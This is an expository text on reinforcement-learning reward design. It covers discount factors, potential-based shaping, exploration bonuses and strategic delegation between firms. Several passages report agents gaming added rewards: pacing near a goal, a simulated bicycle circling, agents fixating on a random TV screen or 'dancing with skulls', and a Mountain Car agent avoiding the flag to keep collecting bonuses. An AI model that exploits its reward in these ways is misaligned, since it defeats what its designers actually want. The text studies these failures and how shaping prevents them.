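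### The same question about discounting

The designer can also give the agent a different discount factor from the one used to judge it. A low discount factor shortens the agent's effective planning horizon. Researchers have studied this choice more precisely than the choice of reward because the discount factor is a single number.

In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) considered agents that learn a model from limited data and then plan perfectly with it. The designer judges the agents with a discount factor $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$, and the agents plan with a lower one, $\gamma$. The lower discount factor can lead to better decisions when the model is inexact, whereas with an exact model its only possible benefit would be to save computation.

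They attribute this to overfitting, in which a learner fits the noise in its data. At $\gamma = 0$, only the immediate reward counts. If each state has a single action with the highest reward, only one policy can be optimal, regardless of the data about the rest of the world. As $\gamma$ rises, more policies could be optimal, and their number eventually reaches at least $|A|^{|S|-2}$ for $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions. In a world of ten states and two actions, that is at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies. The more policies the agent can choose from, the more likely it is to pick one that looks good only because of errors in the model.

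Jiang and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the agent's loss compared with the best policy is at most

$$\frac{\gamma_{\text{eval}}-\gamma}{(1-\gamma_{\text{eval}})(1-\gamma)}\,R_{\max} \;+\; \frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\log\frac{2|S||A||\Pi_\gamma|}{\delta}}$$

where $n$ is the number of observations of each action in each state, $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward and $|\Pi_\gamma|$ is the number of policies that could be optimal at $\gamma$. The first term is the cost of being short-sighted, and it falls to zero as $\gamma$ approaches $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$. The second is the cost of trusting an inexact model. It rises with $\gamma$ and shrinks as data accumulate. The value of $\gamma$ that minimises the sum therefore moves up as the agent gets more data.

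The formula gets the direction right but is a poor guide to the size of the loss. If the largest reward is 1, the designer's discount is 0.99 and the agent's is 0.5, the first term alone allows a loss of 98, and no policy can be worth more than 100. In the typical problem that Jiang and colleagues plotted, the actual losses were below about 5.

A test of this prediction used 1,000 randomly generated worlds, each with ten states and two actions, and $\gamma_{\text{eval}} = 0.99$. The agents had between 5 and 50 records of experience, each ten steps long. The best discount rose with the amount of data, both on average and in almost every world. But it stayed between about 0.4 and 0.65, far below the designer's 0.99, even with 50 records, which give about 25 observations of each action in each state.

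The pattern also appeared in a much larger problem, where the agent had a correct model but could only sample possible futures. Jiang and colleagues let it simulate 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 futures per decision. An intermediate planning depth scored best in all three cases, and the best depth increased with the number of simulations. This is relevant to the Othello results, where Sorg lengthened the simulations without adding more of them.

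Discounting supports convergence better than the rewards in Fish-or-Bait do, because the agent's discount factor itself moves towards the designer's. Jiang and colleagues expect the two discount factors to be equal in the limit, though they only need to lead to equally good behaviour. Many problems have a value, called the Blackwell discount factor, above which the optimal policy no longer changes. An agent that knows its world can use any discount factor above that value and behave in the same way. *On shallow planning under partial observability* (2024) points out that a few states can make this value very high. A short-sighted agent might then do badly in those states even if it does well nearly everywhere else.

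Later work has confirmed parts of this account. Jiang and colleagues had shown that the number of possible optimal policies grows with the discount. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) estimated this number in random worlds and found that it grows gradually. A sudden jump would have made the discount a poor tool for controlling overfitting. *POMRL* (2022) found that more data reduced the loss and raised the best discount.

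The best reward doesn't always move steadily towards the objective, however. *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tested agents that infer a reward from an expert's behaviour. In all four tasks the best discount factor was below the true one, and at moderate amounts of data it fell further below as the data increased.

An agent's preferences can also reverse as its discount factor rises. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a fork where the agent goes left at very low and very high discount factors and right in between. This could happen if the left branch gave a reward of 1 immediately and 2 more after twenty steps, while the right branch gave 2 after one step. At a discount factor of 0.3, the left branch is worth about 1 and the right 0.6. At 0.9 they are worth about 1.24 and 1.8, and at 0.99 about 2.64 and 1.98. An agent whose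 discount factor rose steadily from 0.3 to the designer's 0.99 would first go left, as the designer would want, then switch to the right branch and later return to the left.

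## Which added rewards stay harmless as the agent improves, and which are exploited?

An added reward that stays in place may do harm once the agent improves, depending largely on whether the agent can collect it repeatedly without getting closer to what the designer wants.

### A bonus for getting closer

Suppose an agent stands on a line, 10 steps from a goal. The designer cares only about reaching the goal, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The agent can step towards the goal or away from it, and its discount factor is 0.99. Before every step, it works out the best plan for a fixed number of steps ahead and takes the first step of that plan. With only the goal reward, it needs a lookahead of 10 to find the goal from its starting point. With a shorter lookahead, it wanders at random until the goal comes within range.

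To help short-sighted agents, the designer adds 0.1 for every step nearer to the goal. Steps away cost nothing. An agent with a lookahead of 1 or 2 now walks straight to the goal. An agent with a lookahead of 3 walks nine steps and then turns back. From one step short, going to the goal at once is worth 1 + 0.1 = 1.1, while stepping back, stepping forward and then going to the goal is worth

$$0 + 0.99 \times 0.1 + 0.99^2 \times 1.1 \approx 1.177$$

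So the agent steps back. When it comes forward again, it faces the same choice and steps back again. It never reaches the goal, even though every plan it makes near the goal ends there.

Looking further ahead doesn't help. Over an unlimited future, the direct route is worth 1.87 from the start, pacing back and forth forever is worth about 5.03, and walking nine steps first and then pacing next to the goal is worth about 5.41. An agent with unlimited foresight chooses the last option. It scores zero by the designer's measure, which is worse than an agent that wanders at random and eventually reaches the goal.

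The designer could make the bonus smaller. Pacing is no longer worthwhile when the bonus is below about 0.0205, and even a tiny bonus is enough to guide an agent with a lookahead of 1, so 0.02 would work well here. But the threshold depends on the discount factor. If the designer raised the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.999, the threshold would fall to about 0.002, and the agent with the 0.02 bonus would start pacing. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, point out that the usual practice of shrinking a bonus until the bad behaviour goes away can also shrink the benefit and generally comes with no guarantee.

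In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) reported a real case like that of the pacing agent. They trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because part of every circle earned the reward and the rest brought no penalty. An agent that still fell off after a few metres could not have earned much reward this way, so the flaw in the reward mattered only once the agent could ride.

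Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), give a version of the problem without discounting. Each step has a reward of -1, reaching the goal gives 100, and a step in the right direction earns an extra 3. One step forward and one step back then earn 1 in total, so by repeating them enough times the agent can collect more than any fixed reward for reaching the goal. Forbes and colleagues mention a similar case, a football-playing robot that earned a reward for touching the ball and learned to stand beside it and vibrate.

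### Potential-based shaping

In all these cases the agent earns something for making progress and loses nothing when it undoes that progress. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which added rewards avoid this. The designer gives every state $s$ a score $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and for each step from $s$ to $s'$ adds the reward

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

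Over $T$ steps, the discounted sum of these added rewards is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

The potential of every state in between is added once and subtracted once, at the same discount, so it cancels. The remaining sum depends only on where the agent starts and finishes.

On the line, let the potential be −0.1 times the distance to the goal, so it is −1 at the start and 0 at the goal. The first step forward now earns 0.99 × (−0.9) + 1 = 0.109, and stepping back again earns 0.99 × (−1) + 0.9 = −0.09. From the start, any route that reaches the goal collects exactly 1.0 in added reward. A route that goes on forever also collects 1.0, because $\gamma^T$ shrinks to zero. The routes therefore differ only in the goal reward, which makes the direct route worth 1.91 and pacing worth 1.0. One step short of the goal, finishing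 at once is worth 1.1, and stepping back first is worth 1.08.

| Lookahead | Goal reward only | With 0.1 for each step nearer | With potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | Wanders at first | Arrives in 10 steps | Arrives in 10 steps |
| 3 to 9 | Wanders at first | Never arrives | Arrives in 10 steps |
| 10 or more | Arrives in 10 steps | Never arrives | Arrives in 10 steps |

The same cancellation works for any environment and from any state. If $Q^*(s,a)$ is the best return available after taking action $a$ in state $s$, then the best return with shaping is

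$$Q^*_{\text{shaped}}(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s)$$

$\Phi(s)$ is the same for every action available in a state, so shaping doesn't change which action is best. Klassen notes that the same equation holds for any policy. A policy that comes close to the best possible return with shaping therefore comes equally close without it. This is useful because real agents seldom reach the optimum. The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* credit Porteus with a similar result in 1975, in work on a more general way to transform such problems.

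Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any added reward without this form may lead to worse policies in some environment unless the designer knows more about the environment. Lidayan and colleagues adapt the proof, using a tiny world with two actions. If the added reward favours one action by $\Delta$ more than a potential could account for, they make the other action better by $\Delta/2$. The designer would want the second action, but the agent takes the first. The bonus for steps nearer to the goal would be harmless on a line where the agent could not step back, but the designer would have to know this.

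The guarantee is relative to the underlying reward, so if that reward is only a proxy for what the designer wants, shaping preserves its faults too.

It also applies only to agents that maximise the whole return. Suppose the line stops 20 steps from the goal, and the designer gets the sign wrong and sets the potential to *plus* 0.1 times the distance. An agent with a lookahead of 70 heads for the far end and stays there, because it counts the high potential where its plan stops. With a lookahead of 80, it goes to the goal, because discounting has reduced the potential at the end of the plan to less than the goal is worth. Lidayan and colleagues prove more generally that if an agent plans perfectly over $k$ steps, shaping can lower its return over those steps by at most $2\gamma^k\phi_{\max}$, where $\phi_{\max}$ is the size of the largest potential. A badly chosen potential can therefore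 mislead a short-sighted agent, but the harm fades as the agent looks further ahead, the reverse of what happened with the 0.1 bonus.

Learning has a similar effect. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora compared a learner that receives shaping rewards with one that instead adds the potential to its initial estimates of each action's value. The two make the same updates throughout learning, and with most ways of choosing actions they also behave identically. The potential therefore acts as a first guess about how good each state is, which experience gradually overwrites. A good guess saves a lot of time, and the best one is the true value of each state under the best policy, which the designer usually doesn't know but can approximate. Ng and colleagues based the potential on estimates of the number of steps remaining, and their agents learned faster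 to reach a series of goals on a grid.

### When the episode ends

The sum above leaves one term, $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$. It vanishes if the episode never ends, and it is the same for every route if the episode can end only at one goal. Many training tasks stop after a fixed number of steps wherever the agent is, and then the term can matter. If episodes on the line lasted 20 steps and a spot 10 steps in the wrong direction had a potential of 5, an agent that finished there would keep 0.99²⁰ × 5, or about 4.1, far more than the reward for reaching the goal. Forbes and colleagues credit Grzes (2017) with the fix, which is to set the potential to zero at the final step so that the last step's added reward cancels whatever is left over.

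Forbes and colleagues use the same idea to convert almost any bonus into a safe one. In the simplest version, the agent collects its bonuses as usual, and their total, adjusted for discounting, is subtracted from its reward on the last step of the episode. An agent that foresees the subtraction gains nothing by chasing the bonus, but the bonus still guides a less far-sighted agent. The conversion works only if the agent can't put off the end of the episode. If the episode in the line example ended only at the goal, the agent could keep its bonuses by never arriving.

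### Exploration bonuses that fade and ones that last

Most exploration bonuses are not potential-based, because they depend on what the agent has seen or tried, not just on where it is. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) sorts them by the source of the bonus, which may be an optimistic initial estimate, a visit count or a prediction error. Optimism fades for the same reason that shaping does. The agent starts with estimates that are too high and lowers them as it tries each action and sees the results.

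Bonuses that depend on counts also fade. The best-known example is UCB, a method for choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts. In a common version, the agent adds $\sqrt{2\ln t / n}$ to each machine's average payout, where $t$ is the total number of pulls so far and $n$ is the number of pulls of that machine. A machine with 10 of the first 1,000 pulls gets a bonus of 1.18, and one with 1,000 of the first 10,000 gets 0.14. Because of the logarithm, a machine's bonus rises slowly while it goes unused, so the agent tries it again from time to time. Sorg notes that the total loss from exploring this way grows only as the logarithm of the agent's lifetime. For worlds with many states, Kolter and Ng (2009) proposed a bonus that falls roughly as $1/n$, where $n$ counts how often the agent has tried an action in a state. Such a bonus changes what the agent should do while it lasts, but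 its designers meant it to disappear.

This would get the agent on the line to the goal. Suppose it earns a bonus of 0.1/$n$ the $n$th time it takes a particular step towards the goal. With a lookahead of 3, it still turns back three times, because stepping forward again earns it 0.05, then 0.033, then 0.025. A fourth detour would earn only 0.02, which doesn't make up for the delay, so it goes to the goal and arrives after 16 steps instead of 10. An agent with a longer lookahead would make longer detours to use steps it had taken less often, but on a line of fixed length those bonuses shrink too.

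The bird's bonus for neglected actions never runs down in this way, because it recovers whenever the bird does something else. Such a bonus makes sense if the world keeps changing. Sorg traces the idea to Sutton (1990), whose agent modeled its surroundings as fixed even though they changed. The bonus sent it back to check places it had not visited recently.

A bird that could remember where it had looked might not need this bonus, but it would still receive it. In the best reward found for the original bird, a neglected action can be worth more than six times as much as eating. Even a bird with perfect memory and planning would therefore probably spend its time varying its actions and eat only when eating didn't interfere.

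Bonuses for prediction error can also last because some things are impossible to predict. The agent trains a model to predict what it will see next, and its bonus is the model's error. In a world that the model can learn, the error falls as the agent gets to know each place. But if a television switches at random between 100 channels, even a perfect model will guess the next one wrong 99 times out of 100. Forbes and colleagues describe how Burda and others put such a screen in a simulated maze, where the agent watched it instead of pursuing its task. A programmer who trained an agent to play Pokémon later ran into a similar problem by accident.

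A strong learner still gets stuck at the screen, because it soon predicts the rest of the maze and the screen becomes the only source of bonus left. A reward for what the agent *learns* would avoid this, since a model that already knows the odds of each channel learns nothing more by watching.

Another method, random network distillation, is less prone to this problem. It rewards the agent when one network fails to match the output of a second network whose weights are random but fixed, so there is always a right answer to learn. Yet Forbes and colleagues report that agents with this bonus began seeking out danger once they had used up the easier sources of novelty. In *Minding Motivation*, Villalobos-Arias, Forbes and colleagues (2025) quote Burda and others' name for this behaviour in a video game, "dancing with skulls". The agents stood next to deadly obstacles because such moments were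 rare and so still earned a bonus.

### How much do these bonuses change in practice?

Exploration bonuses became popular partly because of Atari games such as *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a player must do many things right before scoring. In *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019) tested several recent bonuses with the same learning algorithm, Rainbow, then the state of the art for agents that learn action values. The bonuses brought no significant improvement in *Montezuma's Revenge* or in the seven games that researchers regard as hard to explore. In easier games they sometimes lowered the score, and they could do worse than taking a random action now and then.

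This fits the idea that a strong learner gains less from added rewards, but doesn't test it, because Taïga and colleagues held the learner fixed to isolate the effect of the bonuses. Their results can't show whether a weaker learner would have gained more. Rainbow also still struggled to explore the hard games, so the bonuses failed to help an agent that needed it.

Scores alone don't show whether a bonus has changed how an agent behaves, so Villalobos-Arias and colleagues recorded where trained agents spent their time in MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds with rooms, keys and doors. They compared agents with no bonus to agents with a count bonus, a bonus for random behaviour or a bonus for prediction error. They also tried each bonus in a converted form that leaves the optimal policies unchanged. Agents could learn most of the maps without a bonus, which provided ordinary behaviour for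 comparison.

The bonuses' effect on reward depended on the map. In a small world with a locked door, agents without a bonus failed to learn in two of ten runs, and those with the count bonus succeeded earliest. In a larger version, only agents with the count bonus learned the task. They did so in four of ten runs with the plain bonus and six of ten with the converted one. In a world of four rooms with the goal in a random place, all three plain bonuses lowered the reward on average. The agents kept searching rooms instead of heading for the goal.

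To measure the change in behaviour, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues compared how long each agent spent on each square with how long the agent without a bonus spent there. A score of 0 means the two divided their time identically, and 2 means they never used the same square. Across the four maps that most agents could learn, the scores average 0.59 for the plain bonuses and 0.60 for the converted ones, so the guarantee made almost no difference to how far the agents' behaviour moved.

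The guarantee is about optimal policies, and these agents had trained for only a limited time, so their results aren't evidence against it. Even the agents without a bonus were often not optimal. On the emptiest map, several agents with bonuses found better routes than the agent without one. Two agents can also take different but equally good routes, so some difference would appear even without any bonus. Still, the study shows that a reward can be safe for an agent that has finished learning and yet change what a partly trained agent does, for better or worse.

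### Potentials over a whole learning history

Ordinary potentials depend only on the current state, so they can't reward an agent for having learned something. Lidayan and colleagues let the potential $\phi$ depend on everything that has happened since training began, across all episodes. If $h_t$ is the history up to step $t$, the added reward is

$$F(h_t) = \gamma\,\phi(h_t) - \phi(h_{t-1})$$

For example, the potential could be the number of different squares the agent has visited. The agent then earns a bonus for entering a new square but not for returning to it.

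In meta-learning, an outer training process adjusts a learning algorithm so that it learns well in new environments of a certain kind. Added rewards can guide this process, but they can also lead it to an algorithm that explores badly. Lidayan and colleagues prove that rewards of the form above never do this if the outer process finds the optimum. The added rewards cancel as before, leaving only $-\phi(h_0)$, which is the same for every learning algorithm, so the algorithm that earns the most with the added reward is also Bayes-optimal for the original problem. As with ordinary shaping, no other form of added reward is safe in every case.

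Lidayan and colleagues tested this with two slot machines, one paying out 10% of the time and the other 90%, and gave the learner ten pulls. At first, the outer process produced learners that switched between the machines too much. To discourage this, they counted the pulls of whichever machine had paid out first. When they used this count as a potential, the process found good learners sooner and still settled on the best strategy in the end. When they used it as a plain reward, the process produced learners that stuck with the first machine to pay out regardless of later results, even if it was the 10% machine.

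The other guarantee is about the policy an ordinary learner ends up with. It requires a potential that never decreases during training and has an upper limit. Within an episode, the agent's policy can affect the added reward only through the potential at the end. Under these conditions the potential must eventually level off, and from then on the agent has almost nothing to gain by raising it. So for any margin $\epsilon$, after some point in training, the policy that earns the most with the added reward is within $\epsilon$ of the best by the original reward.

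This proof assumes that all episodes have the same length. If the potential settles at 1 and the discount is 0.99, for example, the formula gives −0.01 on every step, so an agent could gain by ending its episode early. Lidayan and colleagues deal with this by subtracting the rest of the penalty when an episode stops early. The proof also doesn't establish how long the added reward takes to become harmless. In a very large world, a count of visited squares could keep rising throughout training, and the agent might still prefer new squares to its goal when training stops.

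A simple test used 100 levers, one of which gave a reward of 10. When the potential was the number of different levers tried, the agent tried more levers than it would have otherwise and then settled on the right one. When the agent instead received a bonus of ten times the entropy of its last ten pulls, a measure of how varied they were, it kept switching between the right lever and the others. In natural logarithms, that bonus can reach about 23 a step, more than twice the reward from the right lever.

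In *Mountain Car*, a harder test, one bonus helps at first and later does harm. A car in a valley has to reach a flag on one slope, but its engine is too weak to drive straight up, so it must first back up the opposite slope to gather speed. The agent gets a reward of −1 on every step until it reaches the flag or 200 steps have passed. Lidayan and colleagues first added a reward for the car's distance from the bottom of the valley. Early in training, this got the car further up the slopes. Later, the agent learned to avoid the flag, because reaching it would have ended the episode and stopped the bonuses. Capability here means the amount of training, and the agent exploited the bonus only after it had learned to drive well enough to collect it.

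Using the same distance as an ordinary potential prevented this but didn't speed up learning. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that the car lost its added reward each time it rolled back down, which it has to do to build up speed. They also tried a potential over the learning history, based on the greatest distance the car had reached at any point in training, smoothed so that one lucky run didn't count too much. This distance can only rise, and the width of the valley limits it. With this potential, the agent learned to reach the flag sooner than it did with no added reward, and it kept reaching it.

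They propose a similar fix for the random television. The designer would reward the agent for the best accuracy its model has reached so far on a fixed set of examples, and would use the error of a separate, unchanging model as an ordinary potential to draw the agent to unfamiliar places. Watching the screen can't improve the model's accuracy forever. The agent also gains nothing from the ordinary potential by staying in front of the screen, because that potential rewards arriving and penalizes leaving.

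Lidayan and colleagues also object to subtracting an agent's exploration bonuses when an episode ends, as the conversion by Forbes and colleagues does. What an agent has learned about its world remains useful in the next episode. A potential defined over all of training preserves that value, but its guarantee takes effect only once the potential has levelled off.

### What safety can cost a limited agent

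Potential-based shaping has no drawback for the agent on the line, which lacks only foresight. Sorg shows that agents with other limits can need rewards that potential-based shaping cannot reproduce. The proof uses two routes that have the same start and end states and the same number of steps but pass through different states in between. Shaping always adds the same total reward to both routes, while a general reward can add more to one of them.

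Suppose a road and a bridge both lead to the same place in two steps. A berry on the bridge is worth 0.1 to the designer, but one crossing in 20 ends in a fall worth -10, so crossing the bridge loses about 0.4 on average. An agent that imagines only five crossings will see no fall 77% of the time, and will then choose the bridge. A penalty of 0.2 for stepping onto the bridge corrects this. Giving the bridge a low potential doesn't help, because the agent loses added reward when it steps on and gets it back when it steps off, so an imagined safe crossing still looks 0.1 better than the road. The low potential would help only if the agent's plans ended on the bridge.

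This is one reason general rewards did better than shaping at some planning depths in Othello, where the agent also relied on samples. Sorg adds that an agent which picks the best of several noisy estimates tends to be too optimistic, because it favours actions whose estimates happen to be too high. This bias arises at every choice the agent makes in a plan, so shaping can't fully correct it.

Shaping is safe for a strong agent because it never changes which behaviour is best in the long run. This also limits how much it can help a weak agent, which may never reach that behaviour and may do better if its reward steers it towards something else. In the fishing world, the best reward for a life of 20,000 steps makes the agent prefer worms to fish. No potential could make a fully trained agent do so. The penalty that keeps the bird out of the dark room works in a similar way.

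A designer can use an unrestricted bonus early in training and then fade it out. Forbes and colleagues describe a method by Behboudian and others that gradually lowers the weight of the added reward to zero. This preserves the optimal policies only because the bonus is absent from the last part of training. The designer has to choose a schedule, and an agent with permanent limits will lose help it still needs. Designers also have to decide when to withdraw process rewards for language models, which a later section covers.

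Sorg's dark-room penalty needs no schedule, because it would fade as the bird's model improved. But the penalty stays if the model predicts badly because the world is noisy. Lidayan and colleagues imagine a driverless taxi that is penalised for surprise, which is sensible near erratic drivers. If the penalty also counted the changing adverts in Times Square, the taxi would keep taking needless detours around the square, however well it learned to drive.

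## Can a perfect agent still do better with a different reward?

An unbounded agent has no faults for a special reward to correct. But the proof that the designer's objective is the best reward for such an agent also assumes that the environment responds only to the agent's actions, that the objective can serve as a reward, and that the agent can observe whatever the objective depends on. Each assumption can fail, and the best-studied failure involves other players who see the agent's reward and adjust to it.

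### Two firms and a visible reward

Two firms, North and South, sell the same product. The price is 12 minus their total output, and production costs nothing. Each firm's owner wants profit and lets an agent choose the output. If its rival makes $q$ units, an agent that maximises profit should make $(12-q)/2$. When both agents do this, each makes 4 units and earns 16.

Now North's owner gives its agent an extra reward of 3 per unit, and South's agent can see this. North's agent should now make $(15-q)/2$ units. Both agents follow their rules only when North makes 6 units and South makes 3. North's true profit, excluding the extra reward, rises to 18.

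| Extra reward per unit | North's output | South's output | Price | North's profit | South's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| 3 for North, South sees it | 6 | 3 | 3 | 18 | 9 |
| 3 for North, South doesn't know | 5.5 | 4 | 2.5 | 13.75 | 10 |
| 2.4 for both, both see it | 4.8 | 4.8 | 2.4 | 11.52 | 11.52 |

Both agents maximise their rewards perfectly throughout, so the extra reward isn't compensating for any limit in the agents. South's output depends directly on North's reward, which Sorg's definition of an environment doesn't allow.

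The reward matters because it convinces South's agent that North's agent will make 6 units. Against a rival that makes 3, an agent rewarded only for profit would make 4.5 units and earn 20.25. South's agent can work this out, so it won't cut its output to 3 against such an agent. If North could instead publish a binding rule to make 6 units, it would earn 18 without any special reward.

Making North's agent more capable doesn't remove this gain. South cuts its output only because it expects North's agent to maximise its reward well.

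In *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?*, Dube (2026) separates this kind of gain from the kind that limited agents get. In the model, people describe what they want to software that acts for them, and they may do better by misdescribing it. If everyone else's software stays fixed, the most a person can gain by doing so is the gap between what the software achieves with an honest description and the best it could achieve with any description. The gap is zero when the software already takes the best action within its reach.

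Suppose bidding software bids whatever value its user reports, in an auction where the winner pays their own bid. The user values the item at 10, and the rival bid is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10. An honest report wins every time but gains nothing, while a report of 5 wins half the time and gains 2.5 on average. The lower report helps by correcting a fault in the software, but North's agent has no such fault. With South fixed at 4 units, the extra reward lowers North's payoff by 2.25, and South's response then raises it by 4.25.

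### Owners and managers

Economists call this strategic delegation. Vickers (1985), in *Delegation and the theory of the firm*, starts from Thomas Schelling's remark that people use thugs to collect extortion money because a thug makes the threat credible. Vickers then considers a monopolist and a newcomer deciding whether to enter its market. The newcomer profits from entering only if the monopolist doesn't fight it.

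Suppose the firm earns 10 alone, 4 if it shares the market with a newcomer and 1 if it fights the newcomer. A manager who maximises profit would share, so the newcomer enters and the firm earns 4. If the newcomer knows the manager enjoys fighting, it stays out and the firm earns 10. The fight never happens, so the manager's taste for fighting costs the owner nothing. The newcomer has to know about this taste before deciding whether to enter, because the two managers behave identically until someone does.

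Fershtman and Judd (1987) and Sklivas (1987) studied owners who choose their managers' incentives. According to *Managerial delegation theory revisited*, they explained why owners who want profit might steer managers towards sales: the managers then compete harder, which forces rivals to cut output. North's extra 3 per unit works the same way.

But South's owner can do the same. If both owners choose freely, they settle on an extra reward of 2.4 per unit, and each earns 11.52 instead of the 16 they would each earn if neither could add a reward. If only one owner dropped the extra reward, that owner would earn just 10.24, so each owner's best reward still differs from profit.

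The direction of the change depends on how the firms compete. Sklivas found that delegation makes firms more competitive when they choose quantities and more collusive when they choose prices. Suppose each firm sets a price, and the number of units it sells is 12 minus twice its own price plus its rival's price. Without special rewards, each charges 4 and earns 32. An owner gains by visibly penalising its agent for each unit sold, because the agent then raises its price and the rival responds by raising its own. When both owners do this, they settle on a penalty of about 0.55, and each earns about 33.3.

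### Evolution among players who can see each other's preferences

Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari applied similar reasoning to evolution in 1992. In their approach, evolution selects preferences, the players act on those preferences, and the results determine the players' fitness. Singh and colleagues' account of animal rewards has the same structure, but in it the gap between reward and fitness comes from the animal's limits. In Güth and Yaari's approach, the gap can appear even if every animal reasons perfectly.

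In *What to maximize if you must*, Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007) studied distortions of a player's true payoff, such as altruism, spite or overconfidence, that can vary in strength and direction. They showed that in almost every game they covered, some amount of almost every type of distortion benefits the player.

The two-firm example shows why. If North's agent gets an extra reward of $e$ per unit, North's true profit is

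$$16 - \tfrac{1}{4}e^2 \;\text{ if South doesn't know,} \qquad 16 + \tfrac{4}{3}e - \tfrac{2}{9}e^2 \;\text{ if South sees it.}$$

With $e = 0.1$, the distortion lowers North's payoff by 0.0025 if South doesn't know about it and raises it by 0.13 if South does. A player that is already making its best choice loses almost nothing from a slight change in its own behaviour. The other player's response affects its payoff in direct proportion to the distortion, so for small distortions the response has the larger effect. That effect can be positive or negative, which is why altruism might raise a player's payoff in one game and spite might raise it in another.

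Heifetz and colleagues conclude that evolution would not lead such a population to maximise its true payoffs. In a model close to the two-firm example, they found that the players' bias settles at a level that approaches 2.4 as the products become identical, the same as the extra reward the two owners would choose. They also conclude that in almost every strategic interaction, a player benefits from hiring a delegate with different preferences.

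"Almost every" refers to whether a gain exists, not how large it is. In the pricing example, an owner who acts alone can raise profit only from 32 to about 32.14. The proof assumes choices that can vary smoothly, such as quantities. When players have only a few options, a slight distortion may not change what anyone does.

### What if nobody can see the reward?

If South can't see North's reward or learn of it in some other way, any extra reward lowers North's profit. Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya, among others, showed that the evolutionary result also depends on observability, since maximising true payoffs is stable when players can't observe each other's preferences at all.

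Most real cases fall somewhere in between. Heifetz and colleagues found that biases still survive when players see each other's bias with a random error of limited size. *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"* (Pardo, 2017) compares two kinds of imperfect signal. Dekel and colleagues had found that a signal that fully reveals an opponent's preferences can upset an otherwise stable outcome, even if players seldom receive it. Pardo showed that an almost uninformative signal can't upset an outcome where each player would lose by changing only its own choice, however often the signal arrives. Occasional clear information about an agent's reward can therefore affect the outcome more than frequent vague information.

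A player also has a reason to mislead others about its preferences. North would do best if South believed North's agent had the extra reward and cut its output to 3, while the agent actually maximised profit. North would then earn 20.25. South therefore has reason to doubt what North claims. The economist Larry Samuelson objected that these models should explain why players can observe each other's preferences instead of assuming that they can. Heifetz and colleagues partly answer this with a version in which players can send false signals, but bigger lies reduce the sender's payoff by more. Biases still persist in that version.

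Another objection, from DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton's *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, is that these models usually assume players always play an equilibrium under their own preferences, which artificially restricts the strategies available. An agent that could commit to 6 units in some other way wouldn't need a special preference for output.

Greater capability could increase or reduce the gain from a visible reward. Rivals better at inspecting an agent or inferring its goals would respond more reliably to its actual reward, but an agent better at faking its goals would give them less reason to trust what they see. Publishing a software agent's reward function isn't enough unless rivals can also check that the agent maximises it.

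### When rivals see only behaviour

Rivals can also respond to an agent's reward indirectly, by watching what it does. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) studies users who report their private costs or values to learning agents. The agents then play the same game against each other many times, seeing each other's moves but not the users' reports. Each agent learns to do about as well as it would have by always making the one choice that works best against its opponents' past play.

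One of their games is the two-firm example in different units, with production costs. In the units used above, a user who understates their cost by 3 per unit raises their profit from 16 to 18. The user's agent then produces more, and the rival's agent learns to produce less. If both users misreport, they settle on understating their costs by 2.4 and earn 11.52 each, as the owners did with visible rewards. In another game, though, misreporting left both users better off and raised one user's payoff from 2 to nearly 3.

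These agents are limited because they adapt to what their rivals have done but don't plan how to change what their rivals will do. An unbounded agent facing such a learner would foresee that if it makes 6 units, the learner will learn to make 3. It could then earn about 18 a round in the long run with profit as its only reward. The user's misreport makes up for the agent's lack of foresight, so a more capable agent wouldn't need it. If both agents can look ahead, the outcome is much harder to predict, because repeated games between such players can have many equilibria.

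### When designers would gain by acting together

When a game has several equilibria, perfect agents can also end up in one that is bad for everyone. *Hybrid Human-Agent Social Dilemmas in Energy Markets* (2026) describes agents that decide for people when to use electrical appliances. Without an added reward, the agents tended to learn the equilibrium that was worse for the group. With an added reward designed to encourage cooperation, they found the best equilibrium more often, and they learned to cooperate even when they gave the future very little weight. Better planning alone might not help, since in a bad equilibrium each agent is already doing the best it can given what the others do.

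In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) look for agreements that benefit every player without anyone having to predict how the game would otherwise go. One example is a version of Chicken in which two players each choose to dare or swerve. Each gets −9 if both dare and 3 if both swerve. If only one dares, that player gets 5 and the other gets 1.

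The players agree to play a substitute game in which every payoff $v$ becomes $0.5v + 2.5$. The payoffs of −9, 1 and 3 become −2, 3 and 4, while 5 stays the same. Halving the payoffs and adding a constant doesn't change which choices are best, so the players should play the substitute as they would have played the original. Whatever they do, neither ends up worse off, and at least one ends up better off.

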